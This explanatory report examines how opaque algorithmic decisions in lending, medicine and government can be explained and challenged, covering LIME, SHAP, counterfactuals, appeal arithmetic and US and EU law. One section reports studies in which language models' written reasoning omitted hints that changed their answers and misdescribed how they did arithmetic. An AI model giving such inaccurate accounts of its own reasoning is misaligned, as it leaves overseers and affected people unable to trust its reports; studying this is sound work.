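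Jocelyn Maclure makes a political argument, which Da Silva sets out and rejects. Maclure starts from Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires people who exercise power over others to justify it on grounds those others could accept. He concedes that human minds are also opaque. But institutions make up for this with hearings, published judgments and appeals, and he thinks opaque AI has no equivalent. He would legally require organisations to be able to explain and justify any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

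Da Silva answers that medicine does have such institutions. Before a new tool reaches patients, it may have to pass ethics review, clinical trials, a safety regulator and the body that decides what a public health system will pay for. Each stage produces reasons for using the tool, and these need not include how it works, just as the reasons for using a drug need not include its mechanism. Da Silva admits that some tools skip stages and that standards of evidence are often too low, but he would raise the standards instead of banning opaque tools. If an analysis of inputs turned up something bizarre in a tool that had long performed well with many kinds of patients, he would investigate but leave the tool on the market.

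Da Silva seems right about whether to use a tool, at least for the lower-risk ones he mainly defends. But courts give reasons for each verdict as well as for holding trials, and the man cannot learn why the bank turned him down from a review done before the lending model's launch. Maclure's argument is more convincing for decisions that resemble verdicts than for screening tests.

### How post hoc explanations are made

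A bank that wants to keep its opaque model can add software that explains each decision afterward. One common method, called LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and runs them through the bank's model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights become the explanation, such as "your debts counted most against you". The sum is fitted only to the output of the bank's model, without any data on who repaid.

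Such a formula can be correct for small changes and still give terrible advice. Suppose a model estimates the risk of default, in per cent, as 10 + 2(n − 5)² for somebody with n credit accounts. The risk is lowest at five accounts and rises with fewer or more. The man has two, so his risk is 28%. The slope there is 4(2 − 5) = −12, so the explanation would be that each extra account lowers his risk by about 12 points. But if he opened six more, he would have eight accounts and a risk of 28% again, and an applicant who started with eight would have received the opposite advice.

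SHAP, the other leading method, uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the rule with two friends who share a $20 taxi ride. If Alice books first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Averaging the two orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob $12.50. SHAP divides a credit model's score among the facts about the applicant in the same way. The man can learn how much of his score to attribute to his debts, but not what his score would be if he owed less.

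For images, software can highlight the regions that most affected the output. Hatherley and colleagues point out that this gives a doctor who disagrees with the output little reason to change her mind. It would be even less use to the woman with the missed tumour, because her complaint is that the software didn't detect it.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues call what people get from these methods "ersatz understanding". If the simple formula always matched the opaque model, the bank wouldn't need the opaque model. So if the opaque model is worth keeping, its explanations must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation for almost the same image. Babic, Gerke and colleagues worry that such explanations will make doctors overconfident and mislead investigators after an accident. They advise regulators not to require these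 explanations, though researchers may still find them useful for generating hypotheses.

Some after-the-fact explanations avoid this fault. The bank could lower the debt figure in the man's file, run the real model again and truthfully tell him that it would have approved him with less debt. He still wouldn't know why the debt mattered so much, but the bank wouldn't have presented an approximation as the reason.

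### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write out their reasons in ordinary English, but those reasons can leave out something that changed the model's answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

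Another Anthropic team traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, internally added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a bank that uses a language model to write its refusal letters can't assume the letters give the real reasons. It could test them in the same way, by changing one fact in a file and checking whether, if the decision changes, the stated reasons change to match.

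### Showing that a decision was right

Perhaps the man doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu distinguish the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that make the act right. In their example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it. We know why he donated, but he wasn't justified, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. Appeal judges usually ignore what privately moved the trial judge and ask whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound.

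Babic, Cohen and Savulescu want people to get the kind of reasons that appeal judges look for. A patient low on the waiting list for a kidney should hear about medical need and each patient's likely benefit, not about the weights in a model built to imitate the one that ranked him. They don't think institutions owe a justification for every decision. Nobody needs one for each purchase by an automated trading program, but people competing for scarce medical care have a strong claim to one. For decisions in between, an institution could provide one on request.

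This would work well for many loans. If the repayments would take up most of the man's income, the bank has a good reason to refuse him, whether its model relied on that fact or on something correlated with it. An employee can check the figures, and the man can dispute them.

An opaque model may be better than people because it detects patterns they can't see. Perhaps the man is likely to default, and the only sign of it is a combination of forty facts that no loan officer would notice. Refusing him would then be correct, but the bank could defend the decision only by saying that the model is usually right. If the bank may refuse people only for reasons that somebody can state, it has to lend to him, and it gives up whatever part of the model's advantage comes from cases like his.

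A sensible reason can also hide a bad decision. Suppose the bank refuses one applicant because his credit score of 680 is too low, and accepts another with 670 because his job is secure. Each letter sounds sensible, and only somebody who read hundreds of them might notice that the bank applies the stricter standard mainly to one ethnic group. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu concede that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, so the real reasons matter at least when there are grounds for suspicion.

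Some philosophers would have a second model write a justification for each decision. They expect flaws in the argument to alert people when the first model is wrong. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu are sceptical, because facts alone cannot settle which values should come first. Busy staff may also accept a well-written argument for the wrong answer.

Buijsman would rather arrange the work so that a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the model. One experimental system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run, and doctors then make the diagnosis from tests they understand. At one health insurer, a model approves the straightforward claims and employees examine the rest without its help, so an employee can explain any rejection.

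A bank could copy the insurer's arrangement, but people would then make all the refusals, with their usual errors. The arrangement would have given the American car lender's machine the simple, low-risk loans, on which it had no real advantage over people.

### The charge of a double standard

People don't reliably report their own reasoning either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Zerilli and colleagues, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argue that people are often wrong about their real motives and that the reasons they invent afterwards hide this. A loan officer who tells the man that his debts are too high may have refused him because she disliked his accent. It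 can seem unfair to demand real reasons from a model when we don't get them from her.

This is a good reply to anyone who insists on knowing the true cause of a decision, but a weaker one to someone who wants a reason he can test. If the man shows the officer that he has paid off his debts, she has to change her mind or find another reason, and she will look foolish if she approves the next applicant with the same debts. A LIME explanation doesn't bind anybody like this, because the man could fix everything it lists and the model might still refuse him. If loan officers often make up their reasons, that is also an argument for checking the officers more carefully.

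The charge does help to identify the right comparison, which is with the explanations the bank's customers got before the switch. They lose little if the bank used to send form letters, but much more if an officer used to go through their accounts with them. The woman at the screening clinic probably loses almost nothing, since two radiologists who missed her tumour could have told her only that they saw nothing suspicious.

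### When an understandable model costs accuracy

Using an interpretable model often doesn't reduce accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones when the data are well organised and each entry is meaningful by itself, like income or blood pressure. Babic, Gerke and colleagues broadly agree, but they expect simple models to be less accurate with images and genetic sequences. Even there, according to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin and a co-author found several studies in which researchers had made image-recognition networks more interpretable without losing much accuracy. There is no guarantee that a good simple model exists for every problem, so an organisation has to try to build one to find out. Rudin would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless somebody has shown that no interpretable model is as accurate.

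That demand seems fair for a bank, which mostly has the kind of data she describes. The model that beat the car lender's underwriters was only a regression equation. Making the same demand of a hospital that wants software to read mammograms could leave women waiting a long time for a better test.

A simple model's mistakes may be easier to correct, even if it is slightly less accurate. Suppose an opaque model would wrongly refuse 500 borrowers and a scorecard would wrongly refuse 520. If a tenth of the 520 learn what counted against them and succeed when they reapply, 468 are left without a loan, fewer than the opaque model's 500. But if the scorecard wrongly refused 600, the same success rate would leave 540 without a loan, and borrowers as a group would be better off with the opaque model.

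Babic, Gerke and colleagues would sometimes give up accuracy even without this kind of gain. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model to decide who gets one, they think patients should be able to know the rules in advance, even if that means using a readable model that predicts kidney damage less well. They would not give up accuracy in software that detects irregular heartbeats, since it doesn't choose between patients.

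### Where a reason matters most

The van buyer has a strong claim to a reason. He can act on it by paying off a debt or correcting his file. The bank has also in effect told him that it doesn't trust him to repay, and he can fairly resent that judgement if nobody will defend it. And a loan can wait a day while somebody writes a proper answer.

The woman at the clinic could have done nothing about the patterns in her mammogram, and a low risk score is not an opinion of her. Before the scan, it would have been more useful to tell her plainly how often screening misses cancer and how the software would decide who got a second reader. Her claim to a reason becomes much stronger after the diagnosis. If software then recommends one treatment over another, she needs to know how the recommendation fits what she cares about, such as living longer or avoiding certain side effects. Hatherley and colleagues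 cite research in which two citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings, which suggests that the public sees some difference of this kind between domains.

When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, it may have had only a fraction of a second to brake. The pedestrian could not have used a reason in that time, and the software made no judgement of his character. But his family can reasonably ask afterwards for everything the sensors recorded and for proof that the company has looked hard for the cause. The engineers may never find out why the software detected him late, though a human driver might have been able to tell the family only that he didn't see the pedestrian.

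## Giving people a way to challenge a decision

Suppose the bank tells the van buyer that his debts are too high for his income. He suspects that it has counted a loan he paid off last year. To get anywhere with that suspicion, he needs five things:

- notice that the bank has decided, and that a model was involved
- grounds, meaning some agreed idea of which mistakes will get a refusal changed
- evidence he can actually obtain, such as the file the model used
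- a reviewer with the power to change the result
- a remedy that comes in time to be of use.

If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. The bank could show him the file and agree that he had paid off the loan, but have nobody who can change a refusal. Or it could take four months to correct the mistake, by which time somebody else has bought the van.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists similar ways for a challenge to fail, and complains that research and regulation have concentrated on telling people why a decision went against them. He examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the finished cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. As Stewart accepts, this doesn't show that getting evidence caused the wins. Strong cases are more likely to reach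 court, and he counted anyone who could make a specific, testable claim about the system as having some evidence, when being able to make such a claim is already much of what a good case needs. In six of the eight cases that failed despite evidence, people had no legal grounds because they were challenging online platforms, which American law shields from liability.

In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) add a practical requirement for government systems that suits banks equally well. Whoever runs the system must be able to reproduce the decision, which means keeping records and old versions of the model. If the bank has updated its model since it refused the man, an approval from the new version won't by itself show whether the old decision was a mistake.

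### Challenge and recourse

Someone who seeks recourse after a bank refuses them is asking what to do to be accepted next time. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that people seeking recourse assume the refusal was sound. Someone who challenges the refusal claims that the bank made a mistake, which the bank may prefer not to find.

The usual tool for recourse is a counterfactual explanation, such as "With $3,000 more in income, you would have got the loan." Software changes entries in the man's file and reruns the model to find the smallest change that would get him the loan. The explanation is true and easy to understand, but it can be poor advice because the software often treats the entries as independent. If he changes jobs to earn the extra $3,000, he may lose the five years of steady employment that counted in his favour.

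Now suppose the file does list the paid-off loan as a debt. The man would have been approved with $3,000 more in income, or if the bank had recorded his debts correctly. The software reports the income figure because that is the smaller change by the measure the engineers chose. So he takes weekend work, gets his loan six months later and never finds out that he had already qualified when he first applied.

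Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank told her how low the ratio had to be, she would spot the mistake, since she could calculate that hers was already lower. But a clerical error can be anywhere in a file, and the explanation may not concern the entry that is wrong. It would be easier to show her the whole record and ask whether it is correct.

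Discrimination is harder to find this way. Advice on recourse leaves out race, sex and age because people can't change them, but someone alleging discrimination needs to test those facts. Testing them one at a time may not be enough. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but would interview her if she were a white man. With ten such characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to try. The employer also has a motive to disclose only the combinations that don't reveal discrimination.

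In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects on political grounds to counterfactual explanations from governments. A child-protection system might tell a mother that she could keep her child if she moved house or stopped drinking. This gives her a way to keep her child, but only by obeying a system she can't question. It also makes the problem hers to fix, so the government never has to defend how it decides.

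Huang and Grote would let people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected using the same algorithm, could have asked whether a better score on the personality test would have got him an interview. The number of questions would need a limit, because with enough answers an outsider could reconstruct the model or work out private information about other people. Paying case workers would also make this much more expensive than sending an automatic letter.

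### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to say what evidence should make a bank change its mind. They hold the bank to its own rule, which is to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above a cut-off τ. Let x be the true facts about an applicant, of the kinds the model uses, and p(x) the real chance that someone with those facts will repay. Then:

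decision the facts warrant: lend if p(x) > τ

decision the bank makes: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x̃ is what the bank's file contains and p̂ is the model's estimate. The bank can make a mistake because the file is wrong, the estimate is wrong, or x leaves out something important about this person.

An error in the file is the easiest problem to deal with. The man shows that he paid off the loan, and the bank corrects the entry and reruns the model. If the result is now an approval, the bank can hardly object without doubting its own model. To make this challenge, he needs to see the data and be able to run the model on the corrected figures.

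The estimate is harder to prove wrong, because nobody can look up the real p(x). Freiesleben and colleagues would have the bank tell each applicant how much equally good models disagree about him. Suppose 12 out of 20 models refuse the man and 8 approve him. The facts warrant only one answer, so at least 8 of the models are wrong about him. Freiesleben and colleagues think such disagreement can justify reversing the decision. But the bank's model is one of the 12 that refuse him, and those 12 may be right. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and disagreement between models seems strong enough only to trigger a review.

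The person may also have information that the model didn't use. If software flags a student's work as cheating, she can produce her drafts. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan called Yaojun. A hospital's model rates him as likely to develop chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

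Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker draws the best possible conclusion from them. A bank can't rely on a reviewer to do that. If the van buyer brings a signed contract for delivery work starting next month, the reviewer has no model for estimating how much it should raise his chances. Grove and Meehl's evidence suggests that people make such exceptions too readily. Applicants also tend to bring only the new facts that help them.

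A LIME explanation gives him much weaker grounds for a challenge. Suppose it indicates that asking for a bigger loan would have improved his chances. That looks absurd, and he may well have found a flaw in the model. But Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a clash with common sense proves at most that the model is wrong about somebody with a file similar to his. Most models are wrong about somebody, so the bank can admit the flaw and still defend its decision to refuse him.

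None of this helps a man who thinks the bank's rule itself is unfair, for instance because the cut-off is too high. He needs an ethical or legal argument.

### Whether appeals reduce the number of errors

Suppose the bank refuses 100,000 people, 5,000 of them wrongly. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so assume that 40% of the wrongly refused appeal and 5% of the others do. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, they correct 1,600 wrong refusals and overturn 950 correct ones, a net gain of 650 correct decisions. The other 3,000 wrongly refused people never appeal, so their refusals stand.

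Appeals reduce errors only if the reviewers' accuracy, a, is high enough:

2,000a > 4,750(1 − a), which gives a > 4,750 / 6,750 ≈ 70%

That threshold is the share of appeals that have no merit. Someone who rejected every appeal without reading it would be right 70% of the time, so a reviewer has to be right more often than that.

The threshold rises as the model improves. Suppose a new model wrongly refuses only 1,000 of the 100,000, and people appeal at the same rates.

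| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals appealed | 2,000 | 400 |
| Right refusals appealed | 4,750 | 4,950 |
| Corrected by a reviewer who is right 80% of the time | 1,600 | 320 |
| Right refusals overturned by the same reviewer | 950 | 990 |
| Accuracy needed to break even | 70% | 93% |

The same reviewers who helped with the first model now add 670 errors. So appeals become harder to defend on grounds of accuracy as the case for using the system gets stronger.

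This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad. If approving a loan that ends in default does twice as much harm as refusing a good borrower, the threshold for the first model rises to about 83%, and the reviewers fall short of that too. If refusing the good borrower does twice as much harm, the threshold falls to about 54%.

Real appeals don't come with a list of which refusals were wrong. The health policy research group KFF (2026), in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, reports that these insurers, which run private plans under America's Medicare programme, fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Only 11.5% of the refusals led to an appeal, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. (Some of the insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures cover every kind of decision.)

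A high success rate on appeal doesn't prove that most of the refusals were wrong. Some of the original requests may just have lacked a document, and patients with weak cases may not have appealed. It also doesn't prove that the reviewers are good. In the bank's first example, the reviewers overturn 2,550 refusals, 950 of which were right.

Reviewers may consider appeals more carefully if their own decisions will be reviewed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three in which a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer rejects the appeal. Government inspectors have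 suggested this as a reason for its higher reversal rate, although the plans differ in many other ways.

### How people review a machine's decisions

Reviewers may simply defer to the model. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment with 292 people, some of whom could adjust the recommendations they received in a prediction task. Participants were less likely to adjust the worst recommendations, and allowing adjustments made the final decisions less accurate.

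The timing of the AI's advice also matters. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with advice from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice affected their judgements, particularly if they saw it before forming their own. A bank could therefore have its reviewers write down their own decision before they see the score.

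Experts may be harder to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. For those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The officers were plainly not rubber-stamping the scores. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the margin of error is consistent with a relative increase of about a quarter in their chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and used the score mainly to decide which files needed attention. A bank employee who has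 to get through many appeals quickly might rely on a score more.

Reviewers who don't defer to the algorithm may still make decisions worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations, though only some of them do better than the algorithm. Lee and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override the recommended default and impose harsher terms when the defendant was Black. But they also cite research on a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff who used their own judgement narrowed the racial gap in investigations from 20% to 9%.

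So a bank can't assume its reviewers are right 80% of the time, or that they are all equally good. Repayment records can test only their approvals. To check for deference, the bank could slip in files with deliberate mistakes and count how many each reviewer catches.

### When appeals make the results worse

Suppose the reviewers for the first model are right only 65% of the time, and the bank can't find better ones. They would correct 1,300 wrong refusals and overturn about 1,660 right ones.

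There is a good case for abolishing the appeal. Some people who win one will take on loans they can't repay. Appeals would do more harm on a kidney waiting list, where moving one patient up moves others down. They also favour people with time and confidence. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest government decisions, and the same is probably true of decisions by banks. If the bank spent the reviewers' wages on improving its model, it could help people who would never have complained.

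The case for keeping a way to challenge decisions is that people are owed a hearing, whatever its effect on the error rate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people see it that way by asking 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Offering a human review after a rejection made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. This effect was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, although it should have been larger at 30% if people wanted the review only to correct mistakes.

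This suggests that people value appeals partly for their own sake, but there are other explanations. Participants may have doubted that an appeal would work at a company with such a bad system. The appeals in the experiment also cost nothing, and nobody had to choose a system in which appeals added errors. Even if people want a hearing for its own sake, that doesn't prove a bank owes them one.

A more practical argument for appeals is that the bank learns from them, which the sum leaves out. If 40 people in a month complain about loans they have already paid off, the bank has found a fault that probably affects many others who never appealed.

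The bank may be able to keep most of the benefit without the extra errors. A reviewer who checks whether somebody has paid off a loan will rarely be wrong, but one who rereads the file and makes her own prediction is trying to predict better than a model the bank adopted because it outperforms its staff. People should therefore always be able to correct the facts and have the bank run the model again. Reviewers should be allowed to overrule the model on judgement alone only if their record shows that they reduce errors.

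### Credit, medicine and driving

Challenges work well for credit decisions. The applicant knows that the bank has refused him, he can check many of the facts, and the bank can correct a mistake by lending him the money. Some laws already entitle people to a human review.

In medicine, the value of being able to challenge a decision depends on the kind of mistake. If breast-screening software wrongly flags a healthy woman, further tests will usually clear her without her objecting. If it wrongly clears a woman with cancer, nobody investigates further, and she has no reason to complain until she finds a lump. A hospital could let women ask in advance for a second reader, but if many did, it would lose much of the time the software saves. Second opinions are more useful after a diagnosis, if treatment can wait. The patient can give the second doctor information that the software didn't have,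 and that doctor should form a view before seeing the software's result.

Nobody can appeal a driverless car's decision in the instant before a crash, and no investigation or payment afterwards can undo the injury. A useful challenge therefore has to come before anyone is hurt and has to concern the whole system. Landau and colleagues want government agencies to give the public notice before they adopt an automated system, partly so that people can find problems before it harms many of them. If the town gave such notice before approving the fleet, wheelchair users could first ask for proof that the cars reliably detect them.

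## What the law requires when a person is refused

The van buyer doesn't have to win a moral argument to get an answer from his bank. American and European law both regulate credit refusals case by case, so a lender whose model is usually right still has to account for refusing him. Governments that stop a benefit or dismiss a teacher have similar duties, although American courts let the general rate of error affect how much procedure they owe. (Injuries from medical software and driverless cars mostly fall under liability law, which works differently.)

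### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain their refusals, and Regulation B sets out how. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, the notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that he can have them if he asks within 60 days. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that he "failed to achieve a qualifying score". So a lender can't explain a refusal by saying only that its model scored the applicant too low and is usually right.

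The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit to accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short, or "age of automobile" even if he has no idea what his old car has to do with repaying a loan. The interpretation also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so a bank whose model uses several hundred facts will name only a few.

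Picking that handful takes some judgement even with a simple scorecard. The interpretation approves comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or everyone who applied. Suppose the man needed 165 points and got 135.

| | His points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 20 | 45 | 50 |
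| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| Time at current address | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| Payment record | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 135 | 170 | 205 |

His largest shortfalls under the first method were in his debts (25 points) and his time at his address (20 points). Under the second, they were in his credit history (35 points) and his debts (30 points). If the bank gives two reasons, either notice would be accurate and lawful, but the first would give him a reason not to move house and the second a reason to keep his oldest account open.

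An opaque model has no such table of points, so the bank has to work out afterwards which facts mattered, using a method like SHAP. CFPB (2022) announced that lenders using complex algorithms must give applicants specific reasons, just as any other lender must. The agency had gone further in a circular, a statement of how it reads the law. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the agency said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm at all if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the agency allowed post hoc explanations only if the lender could check that they were accurate, and warned that this might be impossible with less interpretable models.

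A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with lenders that tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form. The Federal Register version, CFPB (2024), gives the example of a model that rejects an applicant because of his profession. A notice saying that his projected income was too low would probably be illegal, even if the bank believed his profession mattered because of its pay. If a lender cuts a woman's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason. The lender should tell her what kind of shop or purchase counted against her.

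The law is stricter in one way than Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's proposal that institutions give people the reasons that make a decision right. Suppose the repayments would take up most of the van buyer's income, but the model marked him down for his job. The bank can't give his income as the reason, however sensible that sounds, but it can give his job without showing that this is a good reason.

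The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), so a lender can no longer be sure that the agency would enforce the law as the circulars describe. But NCLC (2025) points out that the withdrawal left the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation unchanged. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once without criticising the reasoning in any of them, so a court may still find that reasoning persuasive. Lenders still may not merely cite a score and must still describe the actual factors.

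The bigger change may be in enforcement. The CFPB said it was cutting back its own enforcement and largely leaving the work to others. Borrowers can still sue. Since the April 2026 rule, the notices matter more to anyone who suspects discrimination, because a stated reason that proves false may help them show intent.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used information from outside its own files must also say so. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it (five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries). It must still give its reasons for the refusal. The borrower can also get a free copy of his credit report and dispute mistakes in it, so the van buyer might discover that his report still lists the loan he paid off. These rights have gaps. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes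 that someone refused over his rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record.

### Decisions by American governments

The Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments but not private banks. The Supreme Court set the usual test for how much procedure it requires in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had been receiving disability benefits for about four years when officials concluded from medical reports that he had recovered, and stopped the payments. He argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Court weighed three things:

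- how much the decision matters to the person
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- what the extra safeguard would cost the government, in money and in administrative work.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought medical reports were fairly reliable evidence. The officials had told him their reasons and let him reply in writing, and he could have a full hearing later and recover the missing payments if he won.

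The Court judged the risk of mistakes across cases in general, so a system's average accuracy does affect whether a hearing is required. Suppose an agency stops benefits for 10,000 people a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. Hearings beforehand would cost $1,000 each and catch 600 of the mistakes, at about $16,700 per mistake caught. If a better system cut the wrongful decisions to 200 and hearings caught the same share, that figure would rise to about $83,000, and the agency would have a stronger case for not holding the hearings.

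The bank would not have a case for offering no protections at all. Eldridge got reasons, access to the evidence and a chance to reply before his payments stopped, and the Court relied on those protections in deciding that he didn't need more. The error rate can also be hard to establish. In Eldridge's case, the reversal rate for officials' decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions were counted. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in the year of the ruling that the Court's test treats procedure mainly as a way to prevent mistakes and neglects people's interest in being treated with dignity. His objection resembles the disagreement about whether the bank should keep an appeal that adds errors.

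Courts differed sharply in two later cases in which the government relied on a secret formula. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. The company would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records used in his score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it forbade judges to treat a score as the deciding factor. It also required future reports to warn, among other things, that the method was secret, that the scores were based on group data and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's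 population.

The Houston school district used a formula from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores, and could dismiss teachers who did badly. The teachers saw their own scores, but neither they nor their expert could recalculate them, because SAS kept the formula secret. The district also told teachers that it could not correct one person's data without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change their colleagues' scores.

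In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores for mistakes. The judge rejected their argument that the formula was too inaccurate to use at all. So the formula could be good enough for the district's general purpose and still be an unlawful basis for dismissing a particular teacher. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers couldn't verify.

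The courts could distinguish the two cases by how much each decision depended on the score. Loomis's score was one consideration for a judge who gave their own reasons, while a Houston teacher could lose a job largely because of a number. *Loomis* is still hard to defend, because a defendant who has checked every answer on the questionnaire doesn't know whether the program weighed those answers sensibly, and prison is worse than dismissal. But *Loomis* was decided by a state's highest court, whereas the Houston decision was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, so an agency's lawyers can't assume that other courts will follow Houston.

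### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private companies and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. Under Article 15, the person can ask for the data held on them and for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

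In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on who makes such a decision. A German bank had refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighed the data, calling this a trade secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything. A lender can't easily escape these rules by having an employee sign off on whatever the score indicates.

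The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. But the information the agency later gave her indicated that her credit was very good. The agency said only that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

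An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed much more. In the expert's view, the agency had to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also had to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check that all this was true.

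The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be short and clear enough for the person to see which of her data the company used and to contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't qualify, because most people wouldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is too complicated, and Dun & Bradstreet had to account for the contradiction between the good score and the refusal.

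The suggested explanation is a counterfactual, so it can fail to reveal a mistake in the person's file, as Huang and Grote warned. The GDPR partly solves this by giving the person a separate right to see their data and have mistakes corrected. It helps less when the data are correct but the model is wrong about people like them.

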